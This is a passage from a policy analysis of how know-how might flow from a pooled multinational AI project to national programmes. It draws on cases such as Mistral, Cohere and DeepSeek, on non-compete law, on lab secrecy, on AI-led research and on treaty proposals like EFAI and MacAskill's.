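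Unlike Wang and colleagues, Li and colleagues followed changes within each company and adjusted for workforce size. They also compared companies that had suddenly risen in the ranking with similar ones that had not. The companies that rose were afterwards worth about 10 per cent more, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about 21 per cent. The evidence that they earned higher profits was much weaker. Good prospects may attract both engineers and investors, so a higher value does not necessarily mean that the recruits brought useful know-how. Li and colleagues acknowledge that financial results do not directly measure the transfer of knowledge.

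Researchers found that a small group of companies was taking a growing share of AI recruits. The top tenth received 56 per cent of AI hires in 2010 and 73 per cent in 2022. Membership of this group changed more often than among employers of other staff. In Europe, about a third of the companies at the centre of the AI network lost their place each year. Governments that expect their engineers to come home from a pooled project will have to compete with the companies in this group.

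Neither study covers the moves that matter most for national programmes. Li and colleagues counted only moves between listed companies based in the same region, so their data exclude an engineer who leaves a laboratory in California to start a company in Paris. Wang and colleagues measured gains only at listed American companies. Both studies identified AI workers by keywords in their job titles and descriptions, so most of the people they followed probably never helped train a frontier model.

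### What carries over to a pooled AI project

In the *m* × *a* model, *a* is the chance that a state succeeds if it tries. Kroenig's comparison of states with weapons programmes comes closest to estimating how outside help changes *a*. But states that received sensitive nuclear help often got plants and designs as well as advice. The equivalent in AI would be a member that received a data centre and a copy of the model as well as its returning engineers. If the engineers brought back only their experience, the effect should be smaller than the fourfold increase Kroenig found.

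Balsvik's result applies better to people who bring only experience. Suppose 200 engineers return from a pooled project and each contributes 20 to 25 per cent more than a similar engineer who stayed at home. Together they would do the work of an extra 40 to 50 engineers. That would help a national champion, but it would not replace chips or money. The advantage could be much larger than in Norwegian manufacturing if a few experienced people could prevent a failed training run, or much smaller if other companies already knew the same methods.

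The studies of workers and car makers measure how well existing organisations perform. Gains in productivity are therefore not evidence about *m*, the chance that a state tries to start a national programme at all. Miller's data on weapons programmes do bear on that decision, but governments choose to build a bomb for different reasons than they would a commercial AI system.

One pooled AI project would not produce enough cases to fill this gap. The European Future AI Initiative has seven founding states. If two of them had national programmes ten years from now, nobody could tell from that number whether the initiative's laboratory had caused either one.

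The laboratory will probably employ far more people than it has member states, however, so researchers could learn more by studying its staff. If it kept its list of applicants, they could compare engineers it had narrowly accepted with those it had narrowly rejected, who should be about equally able. Records like the Norwegian ones would show where both groups worked afterwards, and how many joined or founded a company at home that trained its own models. This would give a fair estimate of how much the laboratory had added to their careers, but it would not show whether their governments would have paid for a national programme without it.

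## AI researchers who left frontier labs to found national firms

Former Google and Meta researchers have started companies that France, Canada and Japan now treat as their own sources of AI. These researchers are the closest present-day parallel to engineers returning home from a shared project, since no shared project has yet trained a frontier model.

The table compares six firms with DeepSeek, whose founder came from a Chinese hedge fund. The years are approximate, and "first model" means the first language model a firm offered to outsiders. The last column is partly based on Leicht, who wrote in June 2026 that Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha had not come close to the frontier and called AMI Labs a long shot.

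| Firm | Founders' earlier employers | Years there | Time to first model | State support | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Google DeepMind; Meta | Under 3; about 7 | 5 months | State bank investment, public supercomputer time, military contract | Well behind |
| Cohere (Canada) | Google Brain | 2 to 3 | 2 years | Up to C$240 million for computing | Well behind |
| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | Apple | About 3 | 2 to 3 years | Contracts with public authorities | Left the race in 2024 |
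| Sakana AI (Japan) | Google | About 6 and 11 | 8 months | Subsidised computing | Builds largely on other firms' models |
| AMI Labs (France) | Meta | 12 | Too new to compare | Mostly private money | Trying a different approach |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Google; Meta | Short stints as a student | 7 months | Mostly private money | Some months behind |
| DeepSeek (China) | Chinese hedge fund | About 8 | 4 months | Hedge fund money | Some months behind |

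The firms that started in 2023 all had a model within about eight months, while Cohere and Aleph Alpha, which started in 2019, took two years or more. Cohere took that long even though its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had helped to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The 2023 firms had more to work with: detailed papers on training, open models to study or build on, and investors who had seen ChatGPT. DeepSeek, which had no founder from an American lab, was as quick as any of them. The time a firm took to produce its first model is therefore weak evidence of what its founders brought with them.

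Mistral is the clearest case of people taking current lab practice into a national firm. Some other founders had little frontier know-how to bring. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha had managed AI research at Apple, which was not a frontier lab. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot did research with Google and Meta as a doctoral student in Pittsburgh, but he finished in 2019, before anyone had trained a model like today's. Yann LeCun left Meta in January 2026 after 12 years, according to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026). He had long doubted that larger language models would lead to general intelligence, and he founded AMI Labs to try another approach.

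### How Mistral began

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in spring 2023. Mensch came from Google DeepMind, where he had co-written a 2022 study of how to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size and training data. Lample and Lacroix came from Meta and had co-written the paper on LLaMA, the language model Meta released in February 2023. According to Fletcher and Khan, Lample specialised in large language models, and Lacroix in training and running them efficiently. Between them, the three had recently done most of the main jobs in building a language model.

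Mistral had no product in June 2023 when it raised €105 million from investors including Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company. In September it released Mistral 7B, a small model whose weights anyone could download. The model beat a Meta model nearly twice its size on the tests Mistral reported. The company said the work had taken three months and thanked the operators of Leonardo, a publicly funded European supercomputer in Italy.

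The founders' experience almost certainly saved time. They had to choose data, write training software and judge when a run was going well, all of which they had done within the past year. But much of what they knew was already public. Anyone could read the study on dividing up computing and the LLaMA paper, and LLaMA's weights had leaked online within days of their release. Other European teams had the same papers but did not produce an equally good small model that summer. This is some evidence that the founders' tacit knowledge mattered, although those teams also lacked the founders' €105 million in funding.

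The founders' careers helped them raise the money. Investors could not test the know-how of three people with no product, but they could see where the founders had worked and what they had published. A pooled AI project would give its engineers the same kind of reputation, which would help them raise money at home even if some of their knowledge was out of date.

Mistral came closest to the leaders in February 2024, when it released Mistral Large. The company ranked the model second to OpenAI's GPT-4 among models available through an API. GPT-4 had been out for eleven months by then, so Mistral was still nearly a year behind.

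Mistral was later still with reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, releasing its first one nine months after OpenAI had introduced the type. The founders had started the company with know-how from Google and Meta, but they had left too early to learn how to build a reasoning model there. Mistral adapted its training method from a paper by DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, led a $2 billion funding round that valued Mistral at $14 billion, according to Goldman (2026) in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*. President Macron has urged the French to use Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT, and the armed forces ministry has signed an agreement to use its models. But the data centre that Mistral announced near Paris in 2025 was to have only about 18,000 advanced chips, while the pooled project that Leicht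 proposes would have more than 160 times as many.

H Company, another Paris firm, launched in 2024 with five founders, four of them from DeepMind. One of the four, Laurent Sifre, had worked with Mensch on the study of computing and data. The company announced $220 million of funding, about twice what Mistral had raised at first. Within three months, three of the DeepMind founders had left after disagreements. The table lists the firms that became well known, so it may understate how often such ventures run into trouble. Nobody has counted all the companies that lab alumni started in middle powers, including those that failed.

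### The Cohere and Aleph Alpha deal

On 24 April 2026, Cohere announced a partnership with Aleph Alpha. Schwarz Group, a German retailer which owns Lidl and a large stake in Aleph Alpha, committed $600 million in future financing and agreed to lead Cohere's next funding round. Goldman writes that the two companies are combining their resources, and that Cohere had struggled to keep pace with American rivals that spent billions on talent, chips and data centres.

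By then Aleph Alpha had stopped trying to compete on model size. In 2024 it had turned to helping companies and public authorities use AI, including models that other firms had trained. Germany therefore gave up little frontier ambition in the deal, but afterwards it could less easily claim to have its own language-model champion.

The deal between Cohere and Aleph Alpha shows that national champions can combine without a treaty or pooled project to push them. These two did so because neither could afford to keep up alone. If the number of national champions falls further over the next few years, a pooled project founded in the meantime should not get all the credit. In June 2026, when Leicht proposed that a coalition absorb the two firms' teams, he was already writing of them as one organisation.

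### DeepSeek's home-trained staff

DeepSeek has come closer to the frontier than Mistral or Cohere, mostly with people who trained in China. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people credited on the company's first five papers. They found career records for 201 of the 223 in OpenAlex, a public catalogue that links researchers to their publications and institutions.

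Of those 201 people, 111 had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, but 31 of them for just one year. The 65 American institutions included universities, hospitals and companies, and none accounted for more than three people. Nothing in the study suggests that a group from one American lab carried its methods to DeepSeek.

The Hoover Institution (2026), the Stanford research centre that published the study, updated it in June 2026 to include two newer papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers in China and about 80 had American ties. Among the most central staff, the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten had recorded careers entirely in China. The other 21 had either worked or studied abroad or had no known affiliations.

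The method has a serious weakness because many different Chinese names look identical in Roman letters. In the original study, Zegart and Johnston listed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among people who had moved repeatedly between China and the United States, though he studied in Hangzhou and made his career in China. They also counted a Minghua Zhang with more than a decade at Stony Brook University, where a climate scientist of that name has long worked. Some supposed DeepSeek authors had 2025 affiliations with Boston Children's Hospital or a biotech company. The catalogue probably includes namesakes' details for several employees, which would inflate both their American experience and their academic records.

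OpenAlex can also understate researchers' American experience. It would miss an American job that led to no publication, and a Chinese affiliation can mean work for an American company in China. Daya Guo, one of the main contributors to R1, did his doctorate jointly with Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. He could learn American research practice there without leaving China, much as Mistral's founders did in Paris.

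The author lists also include people who did not design or train models. Of the 197 people credited on the DeepSeek-V3 paper, 30 annotated data and 17 worked on business and compliance. Even so, both versions of the study support the broad conclusion that most of DeepSeek's staff had never worked at an American frontier lab.

DeepSeek's researchers could draw on the published work of American and other labs, including open models, and their owner's hedge fund had bought thousands of advanced chips before the United States restricted their sale to China. The company said the final training run for V3 had cost about $6 million, but Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates that put the full computing cost closer to half a billion dollars. China also has far more trained engineers than any single middle power.

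DeepSeek shows that a country with enough people, chips and published research can stay close behind the leaders without lab alumni. Training in a shared project would therefore probably have changed little for China. The Netherlands or Portugal might gain much more, because neither could recruit 300 suitable engineers from its own universities in a year or two.

### From private labs to a pool

Mistral's founders left Google and Meta, which would rather have kept them. An AI project shared by several countries would employ people whose governments expected some of them to return, and it might have a duty to share what it learned with its member countries. Know-how should therefore pass to national programmes more easily from a shared project than it did from Google and Meta.

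On the other hand, the founders were self-selected. They wanted to run a company and could persuade investors to fund it. An engineer whom a ministry has sent to a pool for four years may only want a secure job afterwards. If only five of a pool's 500 engineers had the ambition of Mensch and his colleagues, a member country's chance of a new national champion would depend on whether one of those five was its citizen.

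Researchers can also found national firms without first moving home. Mensch, Lample and Lacroix already worked in Paris, and Cohere's founders had worked for Google in Toronto, so they could stay in the same city and recruit former colleagues who lived nearby. Leicht expects a pooled project to be spread across several cities, partly to suit potential recruits. Each member country with a site would then have experienced engineers living there from the start.

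Four years in a pooled project would be long enough to learn a great deal. Anthropic's founders spent two to four years at OpenAI, according to Fletcher and Khan, and went on to build a frontier lab. They were leaders there, so an ordinary engineer would learn less in the same time. But their success shows that long service in a famous lab was not what Mistral lacked.

Anthropic could raise many billions of dollars from American companies that also supplied its computing power. Mistral raised far less and had a smaller home market. Money and chips are not always enough, however. Elon Musk's xAI had both, as well as founders from OpenAI and DeepMind, but by mid-2026 it was renting a large cluster of chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Leicht.

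Larger labs also win people back. Three founders of Thinking Machines Lab, an American company started by former OpenAI staff, returned to OpenAI together in January 2026. Fletcher and Khan suggest that OpenAI's resources, or a better offer, may have drawn them. A national champion would find it even harder to keep such people, because it could seldom offer them a comparable supply of chips.

States can also invest in firms founded by former frontier lab researchers without building anything at home. Albania's government committed money to Thinking Machines in June 2025, and Fletcher and Khan see this as a hint of interest in national AI models. Such an investment may give a state better access to AI, but it does not train the state's engineers or give it control of the company.

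Experienced founders have so far helped to create national champions, but none of the middle-power firms in the table has reached the frontier. In the *m* × *a* model, the founders' experience raises *a*, the chance of success, a good deal if success means building a useful model some way behind the leaders. It raises the chance of building a frontier model much less unless the firm also has the necessary money and chips.

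Some governments would settle for a national firm that trails the frontier, because it would give them a model that nobody can switch off and that they can adapt to sensitive data. Leicht recognises those benefits but argues that such a firm would not protect middle powers from the danger they fear most. If the United States keeps its best systems for itself, and those systems bring a decisive advantage, a weaker model will be of little help. If it sells them, a state could buy the better American model instead. This argument leaves out the possibility that access could be unreliable without being closed, as it was in June 2026. A government that expects occasional cut-offs of a few weeks has good reason to keep a weaker model at home.

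### How freely people can move

Leicht bases his case for hiring lab staff on how easily secrets move between American companies. A government could afford a small team. He would pay senior researchers $5–8 million a year each, so twenty would cost $100–160 million a year. Mistral raised more than ten times that in a single funding round.

California law makes it easier to hire researchers from labs such as OpenAI. The state does not enforce non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a rival for a time after they leave, and since 2024 this has applied even to agreements signed in other states.

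Europe and China allow stricter non-compete terms than California does. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was holding some British staff to non-competes of up to a year, on full pay. German and Chinese law both permit up to two years, and in Germany the employer must pay at least half the person's former earnings. A shared European project could therefore delay staff from joining private firms more easily than a Californian lab can, if it was willing to pay them during that time.

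Trade-secret law applies everywhere in the United States, but it works best against people who copy files. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI computing systems to his own account while starting an AI company in China. Prosecutors could show which files he had taken and when, but they would have had much less evidence if he had gone to China with only his memory and judgement.

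xAI has found it hard to hold a new employer responsible. In 2025 it sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking files before he accepted a job at OpenAI, and then sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching staff to get its secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the first version of the case against OpenAI, because xAI had described what its departing employees did but no misconduct by OpenAI itself. The judge let xAI try again.

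A government that openly hired lab staff and told them to bring no files would face fairly little legal risk in American courts. The US government would probably object by other means, such as withholding chips.

### Whether secrecy is closing the channel

Leicht expects this channel to narrow partly because labs are limiting what information each employee can see. The evidence that they are doing so comes mostly from press reports. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security after the release of DeepSeek's R1, and that only staff cleared for a sensitive project could discuss it in shared offices. A few months earlier, the newspaper had reported that Google DeepMind was delaying the publication of some strategic papers by six months.

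Anthropic's secrecy towards outsiders is better documented. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from what METR published. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that some facts about its work would still be useful to a rival. The redactions do not show how much one Anthropic researcher knows about another's project.

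If labs publish fewer papers, outsiders depend more on former employees for information. But if labs also divide their staff into closed teams, each person who leaves knows less, and a government might have to hire ten people from different teams to learn what one could have told it in 2023.

Followers may soon have another reason to want insiders. They have learned a lot by using the leaders' models, and sometimes by training on their answers, which is called distillation. Leicht points out that they cannot do either with a model its owner never releases, and they would not even know what such a model could do.

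Researchers were still moving freely in early 2026, as the return of the Thinking Machines founders shows. Those who leave therefore still carry knowledge out of the labs, though less than before. Nobody outside the labs can say how much less, because that would require comparing what people leaving in 2023 knew with what people leaving now know.

### How quickly know-how ages

The secrets researchers take from a lab can lose their value when the field stops using them or when someone publishes them. Researchers who leave begin to fall behind at once. Mistral had to learn about reasoning models from a competitor's paper less than two years after its founders left their old jobs. The transformer has lasted far longer, and most leading models still use some version of the design that Google researchers published in 2017. But knowing the design gives its inventors no advantage, because everyone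 else knows it too.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

Faster research could make an engineer's knowledge of a lab's methods go out of date much sooner. To use invented figures, if that knowledge used to lose half its value every two years, doubling the pace of research could cut this to one year.

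| Time since leaving | Value left if it halves every two years | Value left if it halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 71% | 50% |
| 2 years | 50% | 25% |
| 3 years | 35% | 13% |

A national champion would lose 29 per cent of the engineer's knowledge to a one-year non-compete agreement in the slower case and half of it in the faster one. A government that took three years to pay for a data centre would lose most of the benefit of that knowledge in both cases.

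Faster progress doesn't necessarily make know-how go out of date sooner, though. A lab could improve its models quickly by spending more on the same methods, and old knowledge would then keep its value. METR's study was also not a controlled experiment, and better results on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cautions.

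Some skills probably go out of date faster than others. The best settings for a particular chip may be useless a year later, but the habit of testing a change on a small model first, or the ability to tell a promising idea from a waste of computing, should last longer. Engineers who return from a shared project might therefore remain useful as managers and advisers even after the specific methods they learned there are out of date.

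### When AI does much of the research

AI agents do a growing share of the work that used to give researchers tacit knowledge. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track this. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that it completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

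Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude study how staff and agents carried them out, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. A separate copy of Claude then rated how far AI had automated each kind of task to produce these figures. Claude may overrate its own contribution, so the rise within six months is more informative than the exact level, and it would still be big even if the ratings were far off.

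OpenAI instead measured how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), is subtitled "The jagged frontier" because the results vary so much. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46 per cent of the time in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate, so better agents may account for only part of the increase.

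The agents' success rate was 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Noticing that a run is going wrong is one of the skills that experienced engineers were supposed to bring home, and agents can evidently do much of that work now. Deciding what to do about a problem is harder, and the 79 per cent figure does not measure how well agents would do it.

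People still made most of the important choices in 2026. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, which OpenAI published that September, says that staff set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what AI agents wrote. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

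Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also suggests that expertise still matters. It analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude's coding tool from October 2025 to April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. If the same is true of frontier training, a good engineer from a pool could direct many agents and be worth more than before. But these were ordinary coding sessions, and probably few of the users were training frontier models.

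Research judgement is also becoming less exclusive to humans. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude did so 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher told the company they had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

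The agents are also changing how people learn from each other. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with failed experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal help channel also declined, and OpenAI thinks agents are answering many of the questions. A newcomer who would once have asked an experienced colleague, and picked up some of that colleague's judgement, now gets a fix from an agent. This is good evidence for Leicht's claim that agents make exchanges between researchers less necessary, at least for technical troubleshooting. It also suggests that four years in a pooled project could teach an engineer less in 2030 than it would have in 2022.

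The engineer would also lose access to the lab's frontier coding agents. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep such agents. A national programme could try to rent comparable agents, but Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, and other labs may do the same.

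If a member left a pooled project with a copy of its model, and that model could do a large part of AI research, the member would have a source of know-how as well as a finished product. The weights would not include the project's data or its record of failed experiments, but rules that covered only what engineers remember would still miss much of what the member could use.

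## What plans for pooled AI projects say about staff and know-how

Anyone planning a pooled AI project has to decide whether members may keep what their engineers learn. The plans so far differ widely on this, mostly because they have different aims. They are evidence of what is intended but not of what would happen, since people can ignore even good rules, as Khan's employer did.

### The European Future AI Initiative

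Governments have adopted only one of these plans, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be a non-profit research laboratory based on open science, with initial funding of more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip designer AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating states plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year on public computers, also for five years. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

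About 11,400 chips running day and night would provide a hundred million chip-hours a year. Mistral's planned data centre near Paris would have more chips, and Leicht's proposed project would have about 260 times as many. Even if the private partners spent their entire €160 million a year on salaries, they could hire perhaps 20 to 40 senior researchers at the rates Leicht expects. EFAI is therefore too small to teach many engineers how to run frontier training, however much know-how their contracts let them take home.

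Its founders instead want research that goes beyond large language models and that pays off too slowly for investors but needs too much computing for universities. The staff would get practice in ambitious research, but little in managing enormous training runs. If one of their new approaches worked, they would briefly know things that hardly anyone else did. Whatever they could write down would soon spread through open science, but their tacit knowledge would stay scarce for longer.

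EFAI's founders would count some loss of staff and know-how as success. The Élysée says that EFAI should help keep AI talent in Europe and lead to a new generation of European start-ups. A start-up founded by former EFAI staff would become a national champion if a government backed it. The Élysée also says that Europe must keep supporting its existing AI companies. EFAI will therefore probably do little to weaken any member's motive for a national programme, and will slightly improve such a programme's chance of success.

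A project can keep talent in Europe without keeping it in every member state. If the laboratory's main site were in Paris, a Polish engineer who left it might well join a French company. Poland has a link to the project through Piotr Sankowski, the head of its IDEAS research institute, who sits on EFAI's advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). An adviser can bring home a good understanding of the laboratory's work but, as Collins's laser study suggests, probably not its staff's skills.

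Companies may be better placed than governments to use what the staff learn. Schwarz Digits, a founding partner of EFAI, belongs to the retail group financing Cohere's partnership with Aleph Alpha, so it already has an interest in a firm that could hire EFAI's researchers. Other employers may appear too. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced on 3 December that eight large European groups would work together on AI projects.

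The states intend to give EFAI the legal form of an EDIC, which the EU created for digital projects run jointly by several member states. An EDIC has its own statutes, which would be the natural place for rules on staff and intellectual property. The term "open science" does not specify exactly what a laboratory would publish. It could release its papers but not its code, or its code but not its record of failed experiments, which an engineer returning home would partly remember.

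### Sharing secrets among members

EFAI's founders want a research laboratory, whereas *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership that trains frontier models. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the blueprint, which was published with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Under its proposal, members would share the intellectual property they develop together, including industrial secrets, which it singles out because frontier labs rely on them much more than on patents.

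The difference between patents and trade secrets matters if a member leaves. A patent's owner can stop others from using the published method, but engineers who leave take trade secrets with them. Urenco's treaty limited what members could do with their partners' secrets. Abecassis and colleagues leave such terms to the founding members.

They also suggest that members could contribute money, computing, data or people, and receive licensing rights in proportion. A state that sent many good engineers would gain both larger rights to the model and the training its people received. This would give states a reason to send their best researchers, whom theorists of learning alliances expect them to keep at home. But it would also increase leakage through members.

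For staff, Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" leading researchers. They calculate that 87 of the world's 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That is a generous measure of who might move, because it includes people who left their country of birth long ago and may not want to return. Citations also do not show who has recently trained a frontier model.

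The project would have a few core sites, fewer than one per member, so that enough good people could work in the same place. National companies would mainly build applications on the shared models and do **post-training**, the later stages that turn a newly trained model into a useful one. Post-training has become an important part of frontier work, and DeepSeek made R1 largely by post-training a model it already had. Firms that specialised in post-training would therefore learn much of what a national programme needs, even if none of their staff had worked in the pool.

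Abecassis and colleagues regard spillovers to domestic industry as a benefit. They argue that the investment would be worthwhile even if the partnership never reached the frontier, because it would still have attracted researchers from abroad and strengthened each member's own AI industry. That is a good reason for a cautious finance ministry to join. But a failed project would also leave its members better able to run their own programmes just when they had lost the shared AI model, and the *m* × *a* model predicts the most national programmes in that case.

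*Building CERN for AI* (2025), a related plan from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, would spread the work further. A central institution would do some research itself and fund outside teams for more exploratory work, as the American defence research agency DARPA does. Researchers in those teams could learn from the project without leaving their university or company, so the know-how would already be there. The project would have trouble keeping secrets, though, because every outside team would need good security, and Urenco's contractors show how easily one can fall short.

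### Stopping national programmes by treaty

The philosopher William MacAskill would restrict national programmes much more. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he drafts a treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite consortium. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. MacAskill calls the plan work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

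Under MacAskill's plan, members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10²⁷ calculations, and would have to let inspectors check that the model could not do much AI research by itself. MacAskill wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI so that, when development becomes dangerous, it can slow down without a rival overtaking it. A new national programme would defeat that purpose, whereas EFAI's founders might welcome one.

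The project would own its models but hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build them, so most of the learning would happen at those companies. Korean or Dutch engineers might work there, but membership in the project alone would not give their countries people who could train a frontier model. Intelsat's European members were in a similar position when Hughes built the satellites and their own firms made parts.

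The United States would have the know-how from the start, and MacAskill worries that it might take over the project. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, so the leaders of every founding state would have a switch to shut them down. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. These measures could stop the United States from leaving with a finished model, but they wouldn't stop the contractor's engineers, most of whom would probably live in California, from training another.

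MacAskill also suggests that other countries could persuade the United States to join by threatening to build a joint system of their own or to forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects. Such threats are more convincing from countries that already have researchers and computers, so the prospect of this treaty could encourage some governments to start a programme that they could later trade away.

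### Making departure expensive

Leicht expects Washington to tempt members away and focuses on keeping them in. Members would commit most of their money, talent and computing in advance, on terms that stop a departing state from simply taking these back. Each government would own part of the project but would forfeit its contribution if it left too early. Leicht admits that governments would find this politically difficult to accept.

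A state that left the project would also have fewer resources at home under Leicht's plan, which would transfer publicly owned supercomputers from their current researchers to the project and absorb many of the national champions' staff. Mistral trained its first model with help from one of these public machines. A founder trying to do the same a few years later might find the machine reserved for the pooled project.

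Governments can commit money and computers more easily than talent. A government can sign over the use of a supercomputer, but its engineers can resign, and a democracy that left the project could not force them to stay in it. The project could also lose control of its data centres, because Leicht would spread them across several host countries. A host country that left could lose its legal right to a data centre and still have the building, the power supply and the local staff.

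Leicht would keep governments out of the project's technical work. Each government would appoint a senior official, with a team of specialists, to pass information between it and the project. These officials would learn what a frontier project costs, what delays it and whom it needs to hire, though not how to train a model. If Kemp and Hymans are right that organisation is often the hard part of a nuclear programme, this knowledge would be very useful to a government that later started its own AI project.

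### What the safeguards would block

These plans cover only some of the rules a pool could adopt. The table adds others that AI labs or partners in earlier projects have used.

| Safeguard | Route it blocks | Cost to recruitment or speed | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing up information | Part of both | Slower work and narrower jobs | British scientists at Los Alamos |
| Waiting period before a new job | Both, for a time | Some recruits refuse to sign | Schaab's work for Iraq |
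| Black box access | Member route, except for the builders | Fewer states willing to send staff | Eurodif |
| Ban on outside training | Neither, but members may not use what they learn | Would-be founders stay away | Urenco and Intelsat |
| Exit penalties | Member route, if the state wants to leave | Slower negotiations | Iran and Eurodif |
| Open publication | Neither | Easier recruitment, but rivals benefit too | CERN |

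Dividing up information would hinder daily work the most. When a training run goes wrong, the fault may lie in the data, the software, the chips or the settings, and someone who can see all four will usually find it sooner. Britain built a bomb despite gaps in what its scientists had learned at Los Alamos, so giving staff narrow jobs would probably delay a member's national programme without preventing it. It would also deter good researchers, who can find broader work elsewhere.

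Waiting periods suit AI better than they suited centrifuges. A one-year wait would have made little difference in Schaab's case, but AI know-how probably goes out of date much faster. A large project could afford to pay staff while they waited. Leicht's budget allows about $3.3 million a year for each of 3,000 technical staff. If a tenth of them left every year and each received full pay for a further year, the project would spend about $1 billion a year on this, less than 1 per cent of its average annual budget. Recruitment is the bigger problem, because researchers in California are used to changing jobs freely.

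A waiting period would also need a court to enforce it. If a Dutch engineer joined a Dutch national champion before the period ended, the project might have to sue in the Netherlands, where the government would want the company to succeed. A state outside the pool could ignore the agreement. Waiting periods would therefore be most effective against private firms in member states, and least effective when someone takes know-how to an outside state, as Khan did.

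Deferred pay could have much the same effect without involving a court. Staff at American labs often hold shares that they lose if they resign too soon. Leicht expects that compensating recruits for these losses would cost at least $10 billion, or about $3 million a person. A pool could defer part of its staff's pay in the same way, and few national champions could afford to reimburse the people who left. But someone who went home out of loyalty might accept the loss.

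Eurodif and Urenco could seal off their machines, but an AI model is harder to seal off because a member's engineers could distil it by training their own model on its answers. The project could limit and monitor such use, but members would resent limits on a system they had paid for. Distillation would not teach the engineers how to train the original model.

A ban on outside training instead leaves engineers free to learn and go home, but forbids their governments to use the most important part of what they learned. It is also fairly easy to check, because a very large run needs thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. EFAI would not reach MacAskill's limit soon. If its chips were Nvidia H100s working at about 40 per cent of their nominal speed, they would need almost seven years to perform 10²⁷ calculations. Newer chips might take about three years.

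A fixed limit on computing becomes less effective as training methods improve. If a new method needed a tenth of the computing, a member could stay under the limit and train a model that once would have required permission. MacAskill's proposal lets the project change the threshold for this reason, although members with national champions could then fight over it every year. Intelsat's ban on regional systems did not last. Urenco's limits on outside commercial work have lasted, but its members were also getting the enriched uranium they wanted.

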